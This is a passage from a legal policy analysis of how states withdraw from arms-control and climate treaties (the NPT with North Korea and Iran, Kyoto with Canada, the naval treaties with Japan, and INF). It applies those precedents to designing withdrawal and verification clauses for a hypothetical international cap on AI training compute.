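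In April 1993 the IAEA referred the case to the Security Council. Every permanent member except China, and most of the other members, seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China would not agree, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, which North Korea refused to do. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The two countries' 1994 Agreed Framework then froze North Korea's plutonium production for nearly a decade.

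The framework broke down after American officials said in 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors around the turn of the year and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. It claimed that it was only ending the suspension of its earlier withdrawal notice, which therefore needed just one more day to take effect. It gave no new statement of reasons, apparently because it did not consider this a new withdrawal. China again wanted negotiations instead of action by the Council.

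The one-day claim has little support in the law of treaties. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but neither the Convention nor the NPT provides for suspending one. If this were allowed, a state could suspend its notice with one day left, return to the treaty for ten years of trade and assistance, and then leave on one day's notice. Asada therefore counts three months from the announcement and dates the exit to 10 April 2003. A compute treaty could settle this by stating that a party may revoke its notice but not suspend it, and must serve the full period again if it later decides to leave. Otherwise, State A could suspend its notice on 28 February in return for talks and keep the option of leaving on one day's notice.

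NPT members have never settled whether North Korea left. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford writes that the chair of their conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the desk, because displaying it would have implied that the country was still a member and discarding it would have implied that it had left. Ford, an American official responsible for non-proliferation until January 2021, calls this a "diplomatic charade". But North Korea's status affects what the other members can claim. If it is still a member, its arsenal is a continuing breach and they can demand that it stop. If it left in April 2003, they can claim only for what it did before then. Governments have been able to leave the matter open partly because no court case depended on it. State A's partners would have to settle its withdrawal date before they could file a claim.

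Lawyers also disagree about what North Korea had breached by the time it left. Joyner argues that it may have broken only its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not the NPT itself. Ford has no doubt that it broke both. Article III of the NPT obliges members to accept safeguards, so a state that hides plutonium from inspectors has arguably breached the treaty too, even if nobody can show that it had started on a weapon. The IAEA could not resolve this, because its mandate covers the safeguards agreements and not the NPT. A compute treaty with a separate inspection agreement would be open to the same dispute. State A could admit that it had withheld its logs from the inspectors and still deny that anyone had shown a breach of the cap. Its partners would be better off if the treaty itself contained the inspection duties and a single body could make findings on breaches of both those duties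 and the cap.

### Sanctions without a finding on the earlier breach

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions, ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. According to Ford, China had until then kept the Council from acting on the withdrawal. The Council repeated the demand in Resolution 1874 after a second test in 2009, and continued to tighten the sanctions until 2017.

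These sanctions had a different legal basis from liability for the earlier breach. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it powers to deal with threats to the peace. A state can threaten the peace without breaking any treaty, so the Council could have imposed the same sanctions on a country that had never joined the NPT. The Council was also trying to change North Korea's future conduct, and it awarded no reparation to the states injured by the earlier breach. Sanctions do not end a state's obligation to make such reparation.

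For the other parties, an order from the Council has a major advantage over a claim under the treaty, because it can bind a state that has left the treaty. Their right to have a breach stopped ends with the treaty obligation, as New Zealand and Iran both found, but the Council can impose a new obligation. On 2 March it could declare State A's model a threat to the peace and order A to delete it, even though the cap no longer bound A. It would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. In North Korea's case, China did not allow sanctions until three and a half years after the exit, when North Korea already had a bomb. If governments waited for equally plain proof of what State A's model could do, that proof might come only when someone used the model in an attack.

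### The principle that responsibility survives

After North Korea's exit, NPT members began to say explicitly that a state that leaves remains responsible for earlier violations. France did so at a preparatory meeting in 2004. On 23 May 2005, US State Department official Sally Horn told the review conference, which members hold every five years, that a state "remains accountable" for violations it has not remedied before withdrawing. *No Easy Out* (Cirincione, 2005) reproduces the main points of the speech.

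In paragraph 17 of Resolution 1887, adopted in September 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state "remains responsible under international law" for violations committed before its withdrawal, and undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. The resolution's text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The final document of the 2010 review conference also mentions the principle, but as the view of many members, not all.

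Joyner thinks these statements add nothing to general treaty law and leave open what a departed state would have to do. He may slightly understate their value. A departing state might argue that arms-control treaties are a special case, in which leaving ends liability for earlier breaches, and so many statements to the contrary make that argument very hard to sustain. He is right that the state's obligations are left open, since neither Horn's points nor paragraph 17 identifies who could bring a claim, what they could claim or before which court. Most of Horn's points cover other measures, such as cutting off nuclear supplies from the moment a state gives notice and using intelligence services to track its purchases.

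Bunn and Rhinelander want the Security Council to act on withdrawals from the NPT, and they base their case on how Article X was negotiated. The negotiators took most of the article from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which only requires a departing party to notify the other parties. American and Soviet negotiators added requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons. Brazil complained that this narrowed the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed, but justified the change by citing the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that members accepted review by the Council when they joined, and that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. Joyner argues that the Council may not veto a withdrawal, and that it would exceed its powers if it ordered Iran to rejoin the treaty. He finds nothing in the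 negotiating record that contradicts his reading.

Bunn and Rhinelander seem right about the Council's power, though they hardly need the drafting history. That power comes from the UN Charter, and under Article 103 a state's duty to obey the Council prevails over its rights under any other treaty, including a right to leave. Joyner's objection is more convincing against an order to rejoin a treaty, since treaties rest on consent. But the Council can instead require a state to admit inspectors and stop enriching uranium, whether or not the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

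Getting the Council to act at all is harder. Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left, proposed in 2020 that the Council decide in advance how to respond to withdrawals. As Ford summarises the plan, the Council would pass a binding resolution that named no country. It would treat any notice of withdrawal, or at least any from a state that the IAEA had already found in violation of its safeguards, as a threat to international peace and security. Sensitive nuclear plants in the departing state would stay under permanent safeguards, and the state could not make weapons with material that had been under safeguards. The plan is attractive because governments would vote before they knew which friendly states it would affect.

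Ford supports the aims but sees little chance of agreement. Iran, and perhaps Saudi Arabia and Turkey, want to be able to leave easily themselves. He thinks Russia and China do not much mind proliferation that mainly troubles the United States. Both countries did vote against reporting Iran to the Council in September 2026, though a former American official could be expected to take a dark view of their motives. Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, think the treaty already favours the nuclear powers and resent anything that would bind them further. Ford concedes that it is somewhat unfair to make leaving harder after states have joined a treaty with an exit clause. He can also imagine a democracy that has lost its allies and faces invasion having a good reason to leave.

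He alternatively proposes that like-minded governments act without the Council. Each would pass a law imposing automatic sanctions on any country that leaves the NPT after violating it. The IAEA, the Council or the government's own authorities could establish the violation. This approach needs nobody else's consent, but a government that makes its own findings could shape them to suit its foreign policy.

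The negotiators of a compute cap could write the consequences of leaving into the original text. Every party would then know them when it joined, which would remove Ford's objection about fairness. The negotiators might borrow Germany's 2004 proposal that a state may not withdraw while it is in non-compliance. This goes further than stopping the notice period during a breach, but it raises the same problem of who decides whether there is a breach. Under either rule, State A could not leave until it had dealt with the weights.

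### What lapses on exit and what stays

When a state leaves the NPT, IAEA inspections under its comprehensive safeguards agreement also end. These agreements cover all nuclear material in a country, and Article 26 of the standard text keeps them in force only while the state belongs to the NPT. Some lawyers have argued that part of the agreement survives as an obligation that arose before the exit. Joyner rejects this because the text of Article 26 is clear and Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases the state from further performance. He describes the result as "a clean break" between the state and the IAEA.

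An older type of safeguards agreement covers particular reactors or batches of material and does not depend on NPT membership. North Korea had made one in 1977 for a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. Ford suggests that every non-nuclear member should agree now to such an agreement, which would take over automatically if that member left the treaty. Members could still withdraw, but inspectors would keep a right of entry.

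Suppliers can also protect themselves by contract. In Resolution 1887 the Council encouraged them to sell nuclear goods only to buyers who accept a right of return. Under this right, the supplier may demand the goods back, along with any special nuclear material made with them, such as plutonium, if the buyer leaves its safeguards agreement or the IAEA's board finds it in non-compliance. The Council also urged suppliers to require that safeguards on the goods continue after the agreement ends. Both measures are recommendations. Horn pointed out in 2005 that the idea of a right of return was not new, since the IAEA's statute already lets the agency withdraw equipment provided for one of its projects if the recipient breaks its safeguards agreement and does not correct the breach.

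A supplier's right to take back what it provided outlasts NPT membership, but it would have achieved little against North Korea, which could build the important equipment itself. Bunn and Rhinelander note that North Korea's plutonium came from fuel rods burned in a reactor at Yongbyon, which it had copied from an already public British design. The uranium probably came largely from its own mines. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists, but training cannot be returned, and this help had begun in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the treaty.

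### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran faces two allegations of breach, and resolving one would not resolve the other. The older allegation concerns uranium traces that inspectors found at sites Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board ruled that Iran's failure to explain the traces put it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The newer allegation concerns inspectors' access to nuclear sites that Israel and the United States have bombed.

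Israel began attacking the day after the board's vote, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began. At the end of the month it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, according to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) prints in Persian. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", a phrase it repeated in a report quoted in Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). That September the two sides agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared the deal void on 20 November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites.

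Some inspections have taken place, including an IAEA visit to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). Apart from Bushehr, the November report records no information from Iran on the state of its declared sites and material. The agency cannot verify how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. It therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it to weapons, though this does not show that Iran has done so.

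Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

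Najafi's argument has some force for the summer of 2025, when the IAEA thought Iran too dangerous for its staff. The argument weakens with time, because France's excuse in the *Rainbow Warrior* case lasted only as long as the emergency, though a second war has made it harder to say when Iran's emergency ended. It does not apply to the uranium traces, because the board had spent years on those and made its finding before the bombing began.

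The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement introducing the referral, explains that the board put this off in June 2025 and again later to give Iran time to change course. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, with Russia, China and Niger against (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The delay had lasted almost fifteen months, while leaving the NPT takes three months' notice. If Iran had given notice on the day of the non-compliance finding in June 2025, it would have left the treaty a year before the board reported it.

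The referral imposes no sanctions. The Council would have to vote on those separately, and Russia and China can each veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He is probably right if the aim was new sanctions, but the finding itself is useful for residual liability. Joyner's first doubt was whether anyone could establish, after an exit, that the departed state had been in breach. The competent body made this finding while Iran was still a member and has now sent it to the Council. Iran disputes the finding, which covers the safeguards agreement and not the NPT, but the evidence and the votes are on record.

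In September 2025 the Security Council rejected a text that would have permanently ended six earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. The resolutions, which require Iran to suspend enrichment, among other things, came back into force later that month. Iran, Russia and China deny that the restoration was valid. If it was, the resolutions would still bind Iran after it left the NPT, because the duties come from the Council.

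Iranian lawmakers have responded to the attacks and the referral with bills to leave the NPT. A lawmaker announced one on 28 March 2026, when parliament was not sitting because of the war (Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026)). It would also repeal the law that put the 2015 nuclear deal into effect and support a new agreement with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Its sponsor invoked Article X (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Lawmakers submitted another bill on 20 September, eleven days after the referral (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). It needed the speaker's approval before parliament could debate it (Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*).

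As of 23 November 2026, Iran had not given notice of withdrawal. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that day that lawmakers would urgently pass an exit law once the country's leadership decided to leave the treaty (Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026)). Under Article X, the three-month withdrawal period would start when Iran notified the other members and the Security Council, not when parliament passed the law. Iran would owe the IAEA full access until that period ended.

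If Iran gives notice, it will have a better claim to "extraordinary events" than most withdrawing states. The bombing of its nuclear sites is plainly related to the subject of the treaty, and is much more specific than the reasons the United States gave in 2002. But Iran could withdraw lawfully because of the attacks and still be responsible for its failure to explain the uranium traces.

### Evidence and chips under a compute cap

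State A's inspectors would legally have until 1 March, but in practice they might have much less time. North Korea sent inspectors home before its withdrawal could take effect, and inspections in Iran stopped on the day the bombing began. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general once recommended that any notice of withdrawal from the NPT should trigger an immediate check on the state's compliance, and Bunn and Rhinelander endorse this. The rule would be sensible for a compute treaty too, but it works only if the state still lets inspectors in.

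The other parties therefore need to gather evidence before they know they will need it. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day. The attacks began before they could, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. The agency's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to near weapons grade is an estimate of 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025. It has described this problem as a "loss of continuity of knowledge" (BSS's *UN nuclear watchdog calls on Iran to cooperate 'constructively'* (2026)). Safeguards depend on an unbroken series of counts, seals and camera recordings. After a gap, inspectors cannot tell from a new count what was removed in the meantime.

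With computing, a fairly short gap in inspections could hide a breach, because State A's chips reach the cap in about 29 days. An inspector who returned after a month and found the chips idle could not tell from them alone whether they had trained a forbidden model. Depositing training records with the treaty's commission once a year would be far too infrequent. The parties would need to send records about once a week and keep the copies outside the country. The treaty could also require the commission to presume that a party used its chips for training if it cannot account for a month of their time. State A would then have to produce its logs to clear itself, rather than protect itself by withholding them. The presumption would need an exception for records lost in an attack, which would give the other parties another reason not to strike the data centre.

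Supply agreements for chips can include the same kind of return clause as those for reactors. If companies in the other countries sold State A its 100,000 chips, their governments could have made the export licences conditional on A's agreement to send them back. The clause should take effect when the commission finds a breach or when A gives notice, whichever comes first. If it took effect only on exit, A could use the chips for another run during the six months' notice. That run would also be a breach, but A might by then be willing to commit one more. Negotiators could also write removal of the chips into the cap itself as a condition of leaving, but a clause in a supply agreement would stay in force whatever happened to the cap.

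The clause in Resolution 1887 also covers material that a buyer produces with the equipment. A chip agreement could likewise cover any model trained on the chips, so that State A would have to give the suppliers the weights as well as the hardware. The suppliers could then claim the weights under a contract that was still in force on 2 March, when the right to demand deletion under the cap had lapsed. This right would be weaker than the equivalent right to plutonium, because State A could hand over the weights and keep a copy.

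Yongbyon shows the limits of requiring a withdrawing state to return what it imported. A state that makes its own chips would have nothing to return, and China, which would be one of the most important parties to any cap, already makes some of its own. Even when the chips are imported, the supplier needs State A's cooperation to get them back. A supplier that keeps the chips at home and rents out computing time over the internet avoids that problem, because it can cut off State A's access on the day State A gives notice.

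## Canada and the Kyoto Protocol, Japan and the naval treaties: leaving before a breach falls due

State A broke its cap before giving notice, but a government that plans further ahead can leave before any breach has occurred. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, sixteen days before the end of the period its emissions limit covered. Ten months after Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it began building a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. When they left, Canada was far above its emissions limit and Japan had been designing the ship for two years, but each could argue that it had not yet broken its limit.

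### Canada's five-year limit

Under Kyoto, Canada had to keep its average greenhouse-gas emissions in 2008–2012 at least 6% below their 1990 level. Emissions in 2009 were 17% above the 1990 level, even though a recession had lowered them, according to government figures in *Le retrait du Canada du Protocole de Kyoto* (Dufour, 2012). They remained about that high until 2012. Before taking power in 2006, the Conservative Party had said that Canada would not comply, according to the ruling on the withdrawal by Canada's Federal Court (2012).

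Article 27 of the Protocol allowed a party to leave on one year's notice. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, according to the official notification (United Nations, *Canada*, 2011). If Canada had waited until January 2012 to give notice, it would still have been a party when the commitment period ended.

Environment Minister Peter Kent said that staying in the Protocol would mean either drastic cuts or sending $14 billion to other countries, about $1,600 for every Canadian family. *Canada out of Kyoto*, a Maclean's article that prints his statement, describes the sum as penalties. Dufour objects that the Protocol contained no such penalty. The money would have bought emission allowances from countries with some to spare, so it was the cost of complying late. The estimate may also have been too high, because allowances were plentiful. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen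 (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that the participating countries together beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, mostly because the targets of former communist countries were so loose.

If Canada had stayed and bought no emission credits, the Protocol's compliance committee would have declared it in breach and deducted 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne it emitted over its limit. Bankes (2011), in *Why Canada should not withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol*, points out that a country could escape the deduction by negotiating a generous target for the next period or accepting no target.

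Daniel Turp, a Quebec law professor, asked the Federal Court to declare the withdrawal illegal. He relied mainly on a 2007 act, which the opposition parties had passed without the government's support and whose stated purpose was to make Canada meet its Kyoto obligations. Justice Simon Noël dismissed the case on 17 July 2012. In Canada the executive decides whether to join or leave a treaty unless Parliament restricts that power, and Noël found no such restriction in the act. He also held that the government did not have to consult the House of Commons, whose 2002 vote for ratification was non-binding. Parliament had already repealed the act on 29 June, after the hearing.

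The ruling concerns only Canadian law, and Noël did not decide whether Canada had broken the Protocol. The ruling suggests that a national law could prevent a hasty exit from a compute cap, but only if that law plainly requires the government to get the legislature's consent to leave.

### Why the limit was not yet broken

If Canada's 1990 emissions are set at 100, the Protocol allowed it an average of 94 a year, or 470 over the five-year period, with no ceiling for any one year. At the 2009 rate of 117 a year, Canada would have used up the 470 in the first week of January 2012, less than a month after giving notice. By the day it left, it would have emitted about 580.

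Even then, Canada could have complied by covering its excess emissions with allowances from other countries or credits from projects in developing ones. Shishlov and colleagues found that nine of the 36 countries that took part throughout emitted more than their limits, and that all nine complied this way. Countries could keep buying until November 2015, after reviewers had checked the final figures. When Canada left, it therefore had almost three years to cover its excess, and its withdrawal released it from having to do so.

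Bankes, a Canadian law professor, anticipated this two weeks before Canada gave notice. He thought there was a strong argument that the obligation "cannot crystallize" before the period ends, so that a country that leaves before then escapes all responsibility.

Dufour, also a law professor in Canada, takes the opposite view. She argues that a country cannot cut its emissions all at once at the end of five years, so the duty was continuous and Canada was in breach all along. Withdrawal shortened the period by only about 15 of its 1,827 days, which proportionally excuses a shortfall of 0.82%. In the units above, that lowers the limit from 470 to about 466, against emissions of 580. She adds that the negotiators barred notice of withdrawal for the first three years and then required a year's notice, which suggests that they did not mean withdrawal to cancel the obligations that came before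 it.

Bankes seems right about the emissions total, since the Protocol sets a single amount for five years and has no rule for dividing it when a party leaves early. Dufour's argument is stronger on Canada's conduct, because a government that abandons its plan for meeting a target and says it will not try is hardly performing the treaty in good faith. But it would be difficult to say what reparation is due for a lack of effort.

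Dufour also considers whether Canada abused its right to leave by using it to escape an existing obligation. She concludes that it did not, because on her reading Canada remained responsible after leaving and so gained nothing. If Bankes is right, Canada did gain by leaving, and it left at the last moment for a purpose its minister had announced, so Dufour's reasoning would count against it. The other parties could have argued that Canada either was already in breach or had abused its right to leave. State A's partners could argue the same, though a court would probably hesitate to find abuse when a government used a clause that every party had accepted.

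### Reports due before and after the exit

Canada had already faced the compliance committee once, as Bankes mentions. Kyoto required each country to keep an electronic registry of its allowances, and Canada's was not fully working on time. The committee opened a case and dropped it in 2008, once Canada had set up the registry. The registry requirement had its own deadline, so the committee could act years before anyone could judge Canada's emissions total.

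The reports due after Canada left were harder to classify. Its emissions figures for 2011 were due in April 2013 and those for 2012 in April 2014. Canada submitted both on time under Kyoto's parent treaty, the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), which it had not left, but omitted the extra information that Kyoto required for checking the limit. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) examines whether Canada still owed that information under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. The duty to report on 2011 survived the exit if it arose along with the duties the report covered, but not if it was a separate duty that arose only when the report was due.

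The secretariat does not choose between these readings and doubts that the answer would have much effect. The committee might have no jurisdiction over a former party. Its remedies included demanding a plan for returning to compliance, which would be pointless because Canada had no limit left to meet. It could also suspend Canada from allowance trading, in which Canada no longer took part. In April 2012, while still a party, Canada had told the committee that further discussion had little value because it would be gone "when compliance is assessed". In July 2013, the committee's enforcement branch could not agree to consider the matter. *Climate Law in Canada* (2014) records that Canada faced no consequences under the international climate regime.

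A compute treaty could remove the doubt by requiring each party to report on its whole period of membership, even if the report falls due after it leaves. State A would then owe its logs for January and February even if the deadline was in April. The secretariat cites a similar rule in the Espoo Convention, a treaty on cross-border environmental assessment, under which withdrawal does not affect procedures that a notification or request has already started. Negotiators could also copy the climate treaties by putting general reporting duties in a parent agreement and the cap in a protocol, so that a party that left only the protocol would still have to report. Canada kept publishing its emissions for this reason, although it could have left the parent convention too.

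### Japan's notice and the *Yamato*

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of both fleets and individual ships. Article IV capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had separate caps of 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 81,000 for Japan. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 stopped Britain, Japan and the United States from starting any new battleships before the end of 1936.

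Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would last at least until 31 December 1936, and any party could end it with two years' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the party did not have to give a reason. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for leaving at the end of 1936. Japan therefore left as early as the treaty allowed, whereas Canada waited almost until the last day on which leaving could still help it.

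The Japanese navy had asked its designers in October 1934 for a battleship with 18-inch guns. They produced a first design in March 1935 and about two dozen more over the next two years. The navy settled on a final version in March 1937, and the dockyard at Kure laid the *Yamato*'s keel on 4 November 1937. The finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons.

None of the design work broke the treaty, which forbade parties to acquire or construct an oversized ship but did not mention designing one. The negotiators banned preparation only in Article XIV, which prohibited preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. It would therefore be hard to read a general ban on preparation into the treaty.

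The ICJ later made the same distinction in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia had spent almost a year building works to divert the river before it did so in October 1992. The court held in 1997 that Czechoslovakia breached its treaty with Hungary only when it diverted the river, because until then it could still have abandoned the project. On this reasoning, a state that assembles everything it needs for a forbidden training run has not broken a cap on training until the run exceeds it.

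Some other warships did breach the naval limits. Finke writes that several parties violated the treaty before Japan gave notice, some only in spirit and others fully. Japan's heavy cruisers, for example, exceeded the 10,000 tons allowed for each. Such a breach was complete once the ship was built, and ending the treaty did not undo it.

The two years' notice gave Japan time to design ships while its rivals remained bound, but it gave the rivals time too. Britain ordered two battleships in July 1936 and laid both keels on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired and ten months before Japan began the *Yamato*. The parties also met in London to negotiate a replacement. Japan walked out in January 1936, but Britain, the United States and France agreed on a new treaty that March. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, with a provision for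 returning to 16 if Japan stayed out.

Britain, France and the United States did not learn during the notice period what Japan was planning. The Washington treaty required each party to report a new battleship's size and the date its keel was laid, but not its design studies, and Japan's duty to report ended before it laid the keel. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and that June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, still well below the *Yamato*'s tonnage.

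### Caps on each run and caps on each year

A cap on each training run works like the limit on each battleship. State A's run in the original scenario breached the cap around 30 January, when its total passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and nothing A did afterwards could undo the breach.

Suppose instead that A trains nothing before it gives notice on 1 September. It starts its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run on 10 February, at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. When its exit takes effect on 1 March, the run has reached about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two-thirds of the cap. The run passes 10²⁶ FLOP around 11 March and finishes in early July, about three weeks sooner than if it had started on 2 March. A has not breached the agreement, although it started the run while still a member and always intended the run to exceed the cap.

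The remedy is to prohibit *starting* a run planned to exceed the cap. Inspectors could often prove the plan from the run's settings, because many training methods adjust the size of each learning step on a schedule that fixes the run's length in advance. Other methods leave the length open, so the treaty might also have to require a declared maximum for every large run.

An annual budget is closer to Canada's position. Suppose the treaty allows each party 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training per calendar year, and lets parties buy unused allowances from one another until the treaty's commission adds up the totals after 31 December. State A runs its 100,000 chips continuously from 1 January, gives notice on 1 June and leaves on 1 December. It exceeds its allowance around 23 June and has used about 1.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly double the allowance, by the time it leaves. A can still argue, as Canada could,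 that it might have bought enough allowances to cover the excess.

Without trading, that defence would be much weaker. If the treaty said only that a party "shall not use more than" 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, the breach would arguably occur on 23 June, since A could not undo computing it had already done. The loophole comes largely from the flexibility that makes a budget attractive to governments.

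Proportional accounting would close this gap by giving a departing state only the share of the budget that matches its time as a party. State A was a member for 334 of 365 days, so its share would be about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would leave owing allowances for another 6 × 10²⁶. The rule can be unfair to a state that does its training early in the year. If a party lawfully used 5 × 10²⁶ by the end of May and left on 1 July, its share would be only about 3 × 10²⁶, so leaving would put it in breach. To avoid this, the treaty could let withdrawal take effect only after the commission has settled the account for the year. Under such a rule, Canada would have remained a party until at least late 2015.

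With interim limits, a state that used too much computing would be in breach sooner. If the ceiling were 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per quarter, State A would have used twice that amount by 31 March, two months before it gave notice. But quarterly ceilings would also rule out a single large run that fits within the annual budget. A better rule would require parties to hold enough allowances before using the computing they cover. State A could still buy more allowances, but it would be in breach on 23 June if it had not done so by then. Kyoto had an interim duty to show "demonstrable progress" by 2005, but it set no figure for judging it.

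### Preparing during the notice period

Finke warns that if AI developers expect a compute cap to expire, they could use the remaining time to prepare for a larger effort, and that the agreement might need amending to cover this. A notice period gives a departing state the same opportunity. Under a treaty that caps only the size of each run, State A could lawfully do all of the following between September and March:

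| Preparation | Why the cap permits it | Clause that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data, or generating it with existing models | Neither activity is training | Count the computing used to generate data as part of the run that uses it |
| Writing the training code and testing it on small models | Each test stays below the cap | Add together all runs that serve the same planned model |
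| Putting up data-centre shells, power lines and cooling | No computing takes place | Require the commission's approval for sites above a stated power capacity |
| Ordering and installing chips | Owning a chip is not a run | Cap the number of chips each party holds, and freeze deliveries once it gives notice |

The first two clauses would be hard to enforce. The same text and code can be used for a permitted model or a forbidden one, and an inspector could rarely tell which a laboratory intended. Banning such work completely would stop much ordinary AI research, so disclosure is probably the most that parties would accept.

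Buildings and chips are easier to count. Similarly, the ban in Article XIV of the naval treaty was workable because an inspector can measure the strengthening under a deck. A limit on sites would also delay a departing state. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If State A needed a new data centre and could build it during its notice period, it could start training on 2 March and finish in late July. If it could not start building until its exit, it would not finish training until late November, even at that record pace.

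A ban on preparation, like the cap itself, would bind A only until 1 March. If A broke the ban by building the data centre early, the others could at least roughly measure its gain by the four months it saved.

The ban would bind the remaining parties too, and for longer. In 1936 Britain could order its battleships in advance because Japan's notice released every navy on the same day. If one state leaves a compute treaty that stays in force, that state may exceed the cap and prepare to do so, while the others may do neither. The others could also give notice, but they would be released later than the first state. The treaty could instead let any party, within a month of another's notice, declare that it will leave on the same date. This would protect the others from falling behind, but a single departure could then end the whole treaty.

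## The INF Treaty and New START: leaving because the other side broke the treaty or the world changed

Canada and Japan left without accusing the other parties of a breach, but the United States accused Russia of one when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. Russia accused the United States of a breach in 2023, when it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Suspending a treaty means that a state stops performing it for a time without leaving. State A could follow either example by claiming that a rival had secretly trained an oversized model first.

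### A missile of disputed range

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It barred both from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty had no end date. Its exit clause, which required six months' notice, resembled the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

From 2014, the US State Department's annual compliance reports accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin, 2019) reports that the United States put the maximum range of this missile, the 9M729, at 2,500 kilometres. Western officials thought Russia had deployed nearly 100 of them by January 2019. Russia said the missile complied with the treaty.

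In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained why the United States believed Russia had broken the treaty. He said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that the treaty banned. In January 2019 Russia put the missile's launcher and container on display. The United States stayed away, objecting that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. Inspectors shown a file of model weights would have a similar problem, because they could count the model's parameters but couldn't tell how much text the laboratory had trained it on.

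The American Society of International Law reported that Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov in turn accused the United States of having breached the INF Treaty since 1999, when it began testing armed drones with the characteristics of banned cruise missiles. Russia also complained that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected these accusations.

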